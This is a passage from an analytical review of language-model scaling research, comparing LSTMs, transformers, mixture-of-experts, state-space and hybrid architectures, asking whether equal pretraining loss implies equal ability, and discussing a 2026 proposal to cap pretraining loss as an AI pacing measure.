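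The LSTM results may also depend on tuning. Gundlach and colleagues first used the dropout settings recommended for LSTMs before 2018, and removing dropout lowered the loss of one small model from 6.5 to 5.9. At the LSTM's fitted exponent, the same improvement would take about eight times as much compute, which is roughly the whole compute gap at a loss of 5.3. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change the exponent. Their transformer exponent agrees with the 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on LSTM scaling against which to check their LSTM exponent.

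The assumed loss floor of 1.9 is less of a problem. Fitting the floor instead of assuming it gave values close to 1.9 for all three models. Floors between 1.6 and 2.2 changed the exponents relatively little, because the measured losses are far above the floor.

### The yearly rate of algorithmic progress

A changed exponent matters for forecasting because many forecasts treat better algorithms as a steady multiplier on compute. The usual figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for 231 models on Wikipedia text and an older collection called Penn Treebank. Their preferred fit has the form

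L = A e^(-g(Y - Y0)) / N^a + B e^(-h(Y - Y0)) / D^b

where Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and g and h set how fast newer methods shrink the two terms. They left out the floor because their data determined it poorly. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, this rate gives a 22,000-fold gain, though later work often dates the gain from 2012.

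The steady rate is an assumption, because the equation uses the same g and h for every year and model size. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation and say no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also warn that some innovations may help only large models.

A version of the fit that gave transformers their own exponents predicted held-out models slightly worse than the version with shared exponents, with a squared error of 0.050 instead of 0.049. This is weak evidence against a change in exponents, because newer models were also larger, and an improvement that came from scale can easily appear as an effect of date in a fit to published results. With shared exponents, the transformer's estimated gain hardly depends on compute. It is 6.6-fold at 10^22 operations and 7.2-fold at 10^25. The constants in the table above imply a gain of well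 over 300-fold at 10^22, but that figure is an extrapolation almost five orders of magnitude beyond the largest runs. It is better evidence of how much the choice of equation matters than of the true gain.

Gundlach and colleagues added up the gains they could identify. The first version of their paper, from 2025, has the most detailed breakdown, for frontier models from 2017 to 2025:

| Source of gain, relative to an LSTM | Compute-equivalent gain in 2025 |
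|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to transformer | 846× |
| Change from the 2020 scaling rule to Chinchilla's | nearly 10× |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | about 2.5× |
| Total | 21,400× |

The first two gains grow with compute and make up 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The first version accounted for a 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, the period usually cited for the 22,000-fold figure, and 2,700-fold of that came from these two changes. The revised total is 3,360-fold. The sensitivity tests on the exponent gap showed that the exact totals are not very reliable, but the two changes made up most of the gain in those tests too.

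By this account, most of the apparent progress came from applying one old invention at larger scales. The first version estimated that all the tested changes together gave about a 6-fold gain for models small enough to reach only a loss of 5.3. Small models have therefore improved far more slowly than the usual rate implies.

The measured rate also depends on the reference model. Suppose developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using steadily more compute but no new methods. Efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, according to the first version, but not at all relative to a dense transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant factor of two. A constant is probably too simple. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, cites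 larger estimates that rise with compute, including one of 7-fold at 10^22 operations. A dense reference would then also show some growth, but much less than an LSTM would.

Forethought also calculated how much efficiency would have improved if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations from 2017 to 2025. Using the first version's figures, the gain would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, so efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, and without another change of that size, the rate at fixed compute would be far lower still.

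A forecaster who multiplies growth in compute by a separate rate of algorithmic progress may therefore make a large error when compute growth changes. Ho and colleagues described a roughly million-fold growth in physical compute and a 22,000-fold growth in efficiency as separate factors. If most of the efficiency growth depends on compute growth, a slowdown in compute reduces both. Forethought adds that the opposite error is possible, because larger training runs may reveal methods that nobody could recognize as useful at today's scale. Both arguments concern pretraining loss, and there is no comparable measurement for methods applied after pretraining.

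### Mamba and other attention-free models

Recent recurrent models resemble the LSTM mainly in carrying a running summary. In *Mamba* (2023), Gu and Dao compared their state-space model with the strongest transformer recipe they knew, at sizes from about 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Mamba matched the transformer, particularly on longer sequences. The paper plots curves but doesn't compare exponents. Still, a gap as large as the LSTM's would have been easy to see, because the LSTM exponents imply that the transformer's advantage would have grown 6-fold over that range, where compute grows about 100-fold if data grows in proportion to size. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced Mamba-2, used the same protocol, range of sizes and transformer recipe. In both papers, the baseline came from the developers of the new design, who had less reason to perfect it.

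The best direct comparison of exponents is for xLSTM, a modern redesign of the LSTM. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTM models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on up to 2 trillion tokens. They fitted loss as a constant times C^-η, where C is training compute, with a separate exponent η for each ratio of training tokens to parameters.

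| Exponent at each number of tokens per parameter | 22 | 44 | 110 | 220 | 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| xLSTM | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

xLSTM had lower loss than the transformer at every level of compute tested, across almost five orders of magnitude. Its exponent was slightly lower at every ratio of tokens to parameters, so the transformer should very slowly catch up. The difference in exponents was largest at 22 tokens per parameter, where a 10,000-fold increase in compute would improve the transformer's relative efficiency by a factor of only 1.8. The LSTM experiments imply a factor of about 35.

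Even the small difference in exponents may not be real, because these fits have no floor. As with the 2022 mixture-of-experts law, that omission can distort a comparison, here by giving the architecture with the lower loss a lower exponent. For example, if the floor is 1.8 and a transformer has a loss of 2.5 and a fitted exponent of 0.048, a second architecture with the same true exponent and a loss of 2.47 would have a fitted exponent of about 0.0465. So if xLSTM had only an offset advantage, the fits would show roughly the pattern in the table.

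The size of that offset depends on how researchers count compute. The usual formula, 6ND, leaves out the compute attention uses to compare tokens, so Beck and colleagues counted each design's operations in detail. When compute was split optimally between model size and data, the two architectures had nearly the same loss for a given number of parameters. xLSTM's advantage came mostly from its layers needing less compute, so the same budget could train a larger model. Most runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens, and xLSTM's advantage grew with sequence length. A compute-equivalent gain measured at one sequence length therefore can't be reused at another.

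The xLSTM developers, too, trained the transformer baseline themselves, and they based the training recipe for both architectures on the one for their own 7-billion-parameter xLSTM. However, they tuned learning rates for selected sizes, and their exponent for the best transformer size, 0.575, was very close to the 0.571 that Porian and colleagues got from a similar procedure. The baseline is therefore unlikely to be seriously flawed, although a modest disadvantage could still explain part of the offset.

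### Hybrids

In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 models with up to 7 billion parameters, including transformers, Mamba, Hyena (which replaces attention with long convolutions) and hybrids. They related each design's best perplexity (e raised to the loss) to the total size of its state, which for attention is the stored information about earlier tokens. In every architecture, perplexity fell with state size as a power law with an exponent of about -0.28, and only the offset differed.

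This supports the idea that architecture changes only the offset, but the exponent describes scaling with state size, not compute. Two designs could share it and still have different compute exponents if their states grew at different rates. The best share of attention layers is more informative about compute. In hybrids of Hyena and attention, it was 25% at every compute level tested, but it should have risen if attention's advantage over the other layers grew with compute. However, the hybrids tested had attention in about 8%, 25% or 50% of layers, which is too coarse to reveal a gradual change.

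Poli and colleagues gave all designs of a given size the same learning rates, based on common settings, rather than tuning them for each architecture. They also found that the ranking of architectures changed when models read single bytes instead of word pieces, with transformers doing considerably worse than the alternatives at every compute level. A fitted offset between two architectures may therefore not hold under a different tokenizer.

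The most careful comparison is *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI. It compares the institute's own Olmo 3 transformer with a purely recurrent model and a hybrid. The recurrent layers, called Gated DeltaNet, can overwrite particular entries in the state instead of only letting old information fade. The hybrid has one attention layer for every three Gated DeltaNet layers. The researchers trained each design at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters and measured the loss at five amounts of data, with the same data and optimizer settings throughout. The compute exponents below follow from the fitted exponents for size and data.

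| Design | Size exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.115 |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.111 |
| Purely recurrent | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.101 |

The recurrent model's size exponent looks much lower, but the uncertainties are wide, and Merrill and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. According to the fits, both alternatives will also save more compute relative to the transformer as the target loss falls. Because their compute exponents are lower, this is possible only if their fitted loss floors are lower too. The floor is supposed to be a property of the text, so the differences in floor and exponent are probably compensating for each other, and the exponents in the table are a poor guide to which design will perform better at large scale.

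When Merrill and colleagues fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every design, the data constant, B, was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, a difference larger than the statistical error. If the other constants are equal, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as much data as the hybrid to reach the same loss. This fit assumes that the exponents are the same across designs, so it measures the difference in B but can't be evidence that the exponents are equal.

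They also offer a theoretical reason to expect equal exponents. They extend the account of Michaud and colleagues, in which a model learns separate skills in order of frequency, by assuming that an architecture can compactly represent only some skills. An architecture that can represent more of them learns more from the same data, which lowers the constants but leaves the exponents unchanged. This conclusion depends on their assumption that rare skills are at least as likely as common ones to be compactly representable. If the skills that a recurrent model couldn't compactly represent were mainly rare ones, its exponent could fall.

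The scaling study's fits predicted the loss of three larger models to within 2%. The 7-billion-parameter hybrid, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, used about 240 times as much compute as the study's largest run. Its predicted loss was 2.142 and its actual loss was 2.136, an error of 0.28%. The error was also 0.28% for the 7-billion transformer, but 1.69% for the 32-billion transformer, which is larger than the 1.4% difference between the two architectures at 7 billion. The fits are therefore accurate enough to forecast the loss of either design, but not the difference between them at much larger scales. At 10^22 operations, the projected difference in loss was 0.042 in the hybrid's favour, with a 95% interval that included zero.

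In the full-scale training runs, the hybrid reached the transformer's loss with 35% fewer tokens. The baseline is more convincing than in the other studies because the institute built Olmo 3 as a model in its own right and the hybrid reused most of its settings. Any remaining tuning bias probably favours the transformer.

### Whether the LSTM result generalizes

The gap in scaling exponent between LSTMs and transformers does not appear to generalize to modern recurrent models or hybrids, at least not near its original size. xLSTM and Mamba kept pace with transformers over ranges of compute in which the old LSTM would have fallen far behind, and with models at least 40 times larger than those of Gundlach and colleagues. Small differences in exponent remain possible in either direction. For a forecaster, moving from a transformer to one of these designs is close to an offset shift, but the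 offset and the best model size need to be measured again.

A likely explanation is that modern recurrent models have adopted much of the transformer's design. xLSTM alternates its recurrent layers with the same kind of feed-forward layers, and Gated DeltaNet layers fit into the Olmo transformer in place of attention. Both grow in depth as well as width. The LSTM differed from the transformer in all these respects, so its lower exponent could come from its single layer, its small state or its training method rather than recurrence. No study has changed these features one at a time.

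The published modern models are also mostly designs that kept up with the transformer in early runs, because researchers rarely use millions of processor-hours on a design that falls behind in its first few. Performer, the approximation of attention that Tay and colleagues tested, by contrast fell further behind the plain transformer as it grew. Equal exponents among the published models are therefore good evidence about designs that laboratories have already chosen to scale, but weaker evidence about a new design tested only in small runs.

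## Whether equal loss means equal ability in different architectures

Most forecasts of ability first predict loss from compute, then predict ability from loss. The first step seems to work fairly well for mixture-of-experts and modern recurrent models once a developer has corrected the offset. The second step fails if two architectures reach the same loss but differ in ability, and then even a perfect forecast of loss leads to a wrong forecast of ability. For example, the Funnel Transformer that Tay and colleagues tested matched a plain transformer's loss but not its test scores. Reasoning training can also change ability without changing pretraining loss, so the cleanest comparisons of architecture use models straight from pretraining.

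Loss is an average over all tokens, so it can hide a large weakness on a few of them. The loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose 1% of tokens need some skill, such as a step of arithmetic, and model A gives the correct token a 90% probability on each of these. Model B has a loss 0.99 higher than A's on those tokens and 0.01 lower on all the others. Both models then have the same average loss, but B gives the correct token only a 33% probability on the tokens that need the skill. If a problem needs five such tokens and each model samples its answer from these probabilities, A gets all five right 59% of the time and B does so 0.4% of the time.

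### Evidence that architecture hardly matters

The best evidence for transfer comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They trained nine versions of Llama, a standard transformer, and nine of Mamba on three text datasets. These models had 59 to 420 million parameters. They also included about two dozen published GPT, Llama and Mamba models with up to 20 billion parameters. In total, they measured more than 6,000 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training.

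They used nine tests of general knowledge, school science and common sense, including MMLU and HellaSwag. For each model, they measured the loss on the correct answer to each question and related it to the loss on ordinary text:

L_test = K(L_text - E_text)^κ + E_test

E_text and E_test are the two floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. If two architectures share this curve, equal loss on ordinary text implies equal loss on the tests.

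Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one thing at a time and measured the area between the old and new curves over a range of 2 bits per byte, a unit of loss that allows comparisons between tokenizers. Changing the training text gave an area of 0.22, which is an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte. Changing from Llama to Mamba gave 0.02, an average gap of 0.01, and changing the model size or the optimizer settings had about the same effect. They also compared pairs of models of about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens:

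| Training text | Loss on that text, Mamba | Loss on that text, Llama | Average loss on five tests, Mamba | Average loss on five tests, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 2.90 | 2.90 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

The match is very close for two of the three datasets. On the third, FineWeb-Edu, Mamba did somewhat better, mostly because of one set of science questions (ARC-Easy), where its loss was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73. An average over several tests can hide differences, as can an average over tokens.

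Lower loss on the correct answer also doesn't always mean greater ability, because a model can give the right answer more probability than before and still give a wrong answer a higher probability. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, although their loss on it followed the curve well. None of the nine tests covers finding a detail in a long text or solving a mathematics problem in several written steps, and none of the models is a mixture of experts.

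Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that other architectures are unlikely to change the curve much, but this claim goes further than their evidence. Some published Llama models departed from the curve, and the researchers suspect the cause was a small design choice, using the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to predict them. They also cite work in which gradually adding layers during training changed how loss translated into accuracy.

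Results for hybrids add evidence for transfer in harder subjects. Merrill and colleagues found that their hybrids' advantage over transformers held in mathematics, code and question answering. But they too measured the advantage in loss, so the result doesn't show how many problems the models could solve.

### Mathematics and reading in sparse models

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence against transfer in mixture-of-experts models. Its models had 8 to 256 experts in each layer, with 2 to 16 active on each token. Every model in the main series had 16 layers and was trained on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics.

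With the number of active experts fixed, adding more experts steadily lowered the pretraining loss. Accuracy on HellaSwag and on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose as the loss fell. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics word problems, accuracy rose at first but could then stall or fall while the pretraining loss kept falling. The loss on correct GSM8K solutions also rose, so strict marking of final answers can't explain the decline.

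At the same pretraining loss, models with more active experts did better at mathematics. Accuracy also peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for this dataset. A fit from loss to mathematics scores would therefore need at least two more variables, active compute and tokens per total parameter. Of the four grades of transfer, this is the one where the simple fit breaks down but extra variables might repair it.

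The pattern remained when Nakamura and colleagues removed GSM8K problems and synthetic problems based on them from the training text. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K and taking the most common of 128 answers from each model both raised scores but left the same rise and fall. They saw a similar decline on two programming tests, but that result is less convincing because those models were trained on the same Python code four times. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data than dense models do. Repetition is a less likely cause of the mathematics result, since the main experiments used only part of each mathematics source.

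Tuning raises a more serious doubt, because Nakamura and colleagues used a single learning rate for every model in their main series. In a side experiment with 16 experts, they found that lower learning rates gave better mathematics scores at the same training loss and hardly affected knowledge. Changing the training recipe can therefore produce the same kind of gap as changing sparsity, and the best learning rate may well differ between sparse and dense models. Nakamura and colleagues also expect that larger datasets could favour sparser models, even for mathematics. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion total parameters, would need about 13 trillion tokens.

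Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple (*Parameters vs FLOPs*, 2025) varied sparsity from 0% to 98% and tuned the learning rate. On tests of common sense, language understanding and world knowledge, models with the same pretraining loss made about the same number of errors at every level of sparsity. On the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and CoQA, where a model answers questions about a passage, denser models did better than sparser ones with the same loss. None of the tests contained mathematics problems, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the GSM8K result.

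A plausible explanation is that experts add storage much faster than computation. A model can keep a rare fact in an expert that few tokens use, and text is full of facts, so extra experts reliably lower the average loss. To solve a word problem, the model has to combine numbers it has just read, and it can use only its active parameters at each step. The sparse models of Nakamura and colleagues had as many layers as the others, so they took as many steps per token but could do less in each. Nakamura and colleagues also suggest that spreading a fixed dataset over more experts leaves each expert with too few examples.

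The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. Abnar and colleagues found that prompting models to write out their reasoning, which gives them more computation per answer, helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones with similar active parameters. But Nakamura and colleagues found no lasting improvement when they activated extra experts only at answer time, so the extra computation may be needed during training. Nakamura and colleagues offer their explanation as an intuition, and Abnar and colleagues say theirs needs further analysis.

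The mechanism also implies that models with unusually high computation per token could be better than their loss suggests. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026), which describes a model that chooses and reuses its layers as it runs, notes that higher loss commonly goes with strong test results in models that do extra internal reasoning. A fit made on ordinary transformers would overestimate a very sparse model's ability at mathematics but underestimate the ability of a model like this, which is the more worrying error for safety.

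### Copying and recall in state-space models

The weakness of state-space models is better understood, and part of it follows from a simple counting argument. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, considered a model that reads a random text of L tokens and then has to repeat it. With a vocabulary of V tokens, V^L different texts are possible. A state of b bits has only 2^b possible values, and each value leads to one output, so the model can copy at most 2^b of the texts correctly:

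probability of a perfect copy ≤ 2^b / V^L

For example, a state of 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the state can hold about 2,050 random tokens. Beyond that length, each extra token divides the best possible success rate by 50,000. A transformer avoids this limit because it stores information about every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Real text is easier than random text because a model can compress it.

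Jelassi and colleagues also found that state-space models copy poorly long before they reach this limit. When they trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as transformers did. They then gave published models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one person's number. With at least 70 entries, a Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Both families were trained on the Pile, and Mamba generally had slightly lower loss than Pythia at the same size, so a forecast based on loss would have favoured Mamba.

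*Zoology* (2023), an earlier study, compared attention with gated convolutions, another attention-free design, in models of 70 to 360 million parameters. On average, 82% of the gap in perplexity came from tokens that require associative recall, which means repeating a pairing from earlier in the text, such as a first name and the surname that followed it. On all other tokens there was no gap. Someone who saw only the average loss would probably conclude that the convolution models were slightly worse at everything, rather than much worse at associative recall.

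Newer recurrent models show the same split at larger scale. At Meta, Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 transformers and recurrent models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The recurrent designs were Mamba-2, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet, the last two in improved versions. Half of the models also had Canon layers, which mix each token with the three before it. The recall test gives five people's birth years, mixed with unrelated Wikipedia text, and asks for the first person's year. These are the results at 8 billion parameters:

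| Tokens of unrelated text | Transformers | Recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| None | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 | over 97% | at most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon layers | at most 50.2% |

One pair of 8-billion-parameter models comes close to a direct test of whether equal loss means equal ability. With Canon layers, the transformer had a perplexity of 9.19 on Wikipedia text and Gated DeltaNet had 9.20. Gated DeltaNet averaged slightly higher on 13 standard benchmarks, 68.2 to 67.7. But with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text in the context, it recalled a person's birth year at most 68.2% of the time, while the transformer recalled it more than 97% of the time.

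The counting argument can't explain this gap, because each layer of these recurrent models has a state of about a million numbers, far more than five names and years require. Allen-Zhu thinks the models are slow to learn what to keep. Because the question comes last, a recurrent model has to learn to keep the pairs in its state while it processes other text, whereas a transformer keeps every token anyway.

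*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested the learning explanation by putting the question before the phone book. A model then needs to remember only one entry, but two Mamba-2 models of about 7 and 8 billion parameters still did badly on long lists. Marking the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled the 8-billion model's accuracy on them. In Mamba, a gate controls how much of each token enters the state. The model needed nearly ten layers to represent clearly which entry the question was about, and the gates took several more to respond. By then, the entry had already passed through many of the layers that matter for storing the number. When Yarden and colleagues manually increased the gates on the digits of the correct number, accuracy was nearly perfect.

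Jelassi and colleagues found that small state-space models could solve a similar question-first task when trained only on that task. The architecture can therefore do the task, but ordinary pretraining doesn't reliably teach it. The difference matters for forecasting because slow learning may improve with scale, whereas a memory limit is permanent for a given state size. In Allen-Zhu's runs, the recall of Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers after 2,000 tokens rose from 48% at 1.3 billion parameters to 55% at 3 billion and 68% at 8 billion. For gated linear attention, it rose from 48% to 71% and then fell to 67%, so the trend is too unreliable to extrapolate.

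### What hybrids have changed

Hybrids remove most of the recall problem by keeping some attention layers. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) found that an 8-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention was nearly perfect on the phone-book task up to its training length of about 4,000 tokens, and stayed accurate up to 5,500. After further training on 50 billion tokens, a version built for 128,000-token texts could do the task up to that full length. The hybrids matched or beat comparable transformers on most long-text tasks. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) likewise found that linear attention alone was close to ordinary attention on most tests but worse at retrieval, where hybrids outperformed ordinary attention. The larger of its two models uses ordinary attention in only one layer out of eight.

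The old recall results are therefore a poor guide to the hybrids that laboratories now build, but equal loss can still mislead during a hybrid's training. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, compared a transformer with six hybrids in which every second layer used a mechanism that needs less compute, either a recurrent layer or attention limited to a window of recent tokens. The models' ordinary loss curves almost overlapped. A version of perplexity that tracks long-text ability differed considerably between them when training data were limited, but the differences shrank with more training.

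Qiao and colleagues traced long-range recall to the full-attention layers. Limiting those layers to about 2,000 tokens sharply worsened the long-text measure in every hybrid, while limiting the other layers hardly changed it. The hybrids with the largest windows learned long-range recall most slowly, apparently because the window already held most of what the model needed to predict the next token. Most of these models had at most about 100 million parameters, excluding embedding tables, but were trained on up to 1,000 tokens per parameter. A large model trained on far fewer tokens per parameter might still be at the stage where hybrids with equal loss differ in ability.

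### Which tests each study used

The studies for and against transfer conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly tested different abilities.

| Study | Architectures | Ability followed loss | Ability departed from loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | GPT, Llama and Mamba | Knowledge, science, common sense | Not found on the nine tests |
| Abnar and colleagues | Dense and mixture-of-experts | Knowledge, common sense, language understanding | Reading comprehension |
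| Nakamura and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts of varying sparsity | TriviaQA, HellaSwag | Mathematics, programming |
| Jelassi and colleagues | Pythia and Mamba | Questions on short paragraphs | Copying, phone-book lookup |
| Allen-Zhu | Llama and recurrent models | Average of 13 standard benchmarks | Recall of a birth year |

HellaSwag scores followed loss in each of the first three studies. The strongest sign that the choice of test explains the disagreement comes from Mayilvahanan and colleagues and Jelassi and colleagues, who both used published Pythia and Mamba models trained on the Pile. These families share a curve on questions about knowledge and common sense but differ greatly at looking up a phone number.

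Scale is also part of the explanation, because small models of either architecture may fail a test, which then can't distinguish them. Allen-Zhu also asked models to work out a person's birth year in two steps, from a statement that the person was born in the same year as someone else. Nearly every model scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' 420-million-parameter models would probably have failed most mathematics problems whatever their architecture, so equal scores on those problems would have been little evidence of equal ability.

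A forecaster can therefore use the same fit from loss to ability across architectures with some confidence for knowledge and common sense, provided the training data stay similar. For recall and multi-step problems, the forecaster needs to recheck the fit on every new architecture. Many of the abilities that matter for safety involve recall and multi-step problems. For example, an agent that breaks into a computer network has to keep track of exact details and plan many steps.

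### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test this decisively by training a dense transformer, mixture-of-experts models at two levels of sparsity, a purely recurrent model and a hybrid on the same text, with the learning rate tuned for each. They would compare the models at several matched values of loss instead of at equal size or equal compute. They would test every model on knowledge, recall at several text lengths and multi-step mathematics, using models large enough that the dense one scores well above chance on every test. They would then fit each test score as a function of loss using only the dense models, and measure how well that fit predicts the scores of the other architectures.

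The experiment also needs a control group of extra dense models trained with different learning rates and random seeds, because Nakamura and colleagues showed that the learning rate alone can change mathematics scores at equal loss. If the other architectures depart from the fit no more than these dense models do, the fit transfers, and the earlier failures probably came from the training recipe. If only the recurrent model departs, and only on recall, a forecaster could keep the fit and add a separate loss for tokens that depend on recall, as in *Zoology*. If mathematics scores still depend on sparsity after tuning, forecasters should add active compute to the fit as another variable.

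Allen-Zhu's runs come closest to testing whether equal loss means equal ability. They use shared data, tuned learning rates and a direct test of recall, but include no mixture-of-experts models or written mathematics problems. Each run with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens cost roughly $100,000, so running five designs at three learning rates would cost about $1.5 million, not counting repeats with new seeds.

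## Reasoning models and the proposal to limit pretraining loss

Reasoning training can raise a model's ability without changing its pretraining loss, so a fit that predicts ability from loss can fail even when the network stays the same. This problem began to matter in practice in November 2026, when Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own loss curve.

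### The proposal

Pachocki argues that most AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text. If so, loss tracks the main source of progress. Under the proposal, developers would commit to common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone.

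OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code. In remarks collected in *GPT 4.5*, the team behind that model said the company's codebase was the best text to test on, because the code is not public and the models have not trained on it. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main loss values. The middle column below converts each loss L into e^-L, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct token.

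| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| about 0.76 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities expected |

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, Pachocki gives four reasons to prefer loss. Loss sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and unlike benchmarks, it does not saturate. It can give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may itself be risky.

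The warning would be vague, however. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. People matched the mathematical results to a loss of 0.76 only after a model had produced them. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is that something important will happen, without specifying what, so a regulator could not use it to set a limit for a particular danger.

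Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list as follows:

- Loss is hard to compare between developers.
- A loss value is detached from evaluations that developers can act on.
- Loss misses advances made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor.

GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's code, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's. The two models score 176.4 and 179.4 on Anthropic's capability index, so the large difference in loss is almost no guide to their relative ability. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains, each company tests on its own code, and outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves. Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, which would remove most of this weakness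 if the measure also accounted for different tokenizers.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Missing what happens after pretraining is a deeper problem, because better measurement of loss can't fix it. Kaplan put OpenAI's published losses next to scores on Anthropic's index, and 机器之心 reports these values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
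| o3 (reasoning model) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose developers had agreed not to go below a pretraining loss of 0.89. That limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have done the same. No limit could have stopped only o3, because any limit that stops o3 also stops GPT-4.5.

Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 gives a rough estimate of how much pretraining would have been needed to match o3. Between those two models, loss fell by 0.028 and the index score rose by 10 points. At that rate, a model without reasoning training would need a loss of about 0.84 to reach o3's score. OpenAI's loss was then falling by about 0.022 a year, so the gain from reasoning training was equivalent to nearly three years of pretraining progress. The slope is uncertain because it comes from only two models, but even if it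 were twice as steep, the gain would still be equivalent to well over a year of progress.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their index scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Among the 2026 models, an unreleased model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored 1.6 points lower.

The index is unlikely to have produced the pattern. Anthropic adapted its version from Epoch AI's, using about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the notes in *Epoch AI*, scores on the two versions are not directly comparable because few results link the internal and public data. Still, o3 scores 147 on Epoch AI's public index, close to its 149 on Anthropic's. A larger concern is that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.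 This could distort comparisons between the companies, but not the ordering of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3.

A difference in architecture is also an unlikely cause. OpenAI has not published the designs of these models, but GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses, as one would expect if they shared a pretrained model or used very similar ones. The extra 22 points would then come from further training and longer computation at answer time. The fit from loss to ability can therefore fail badly with little or no change in architecture.

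### A correction that goes out of date

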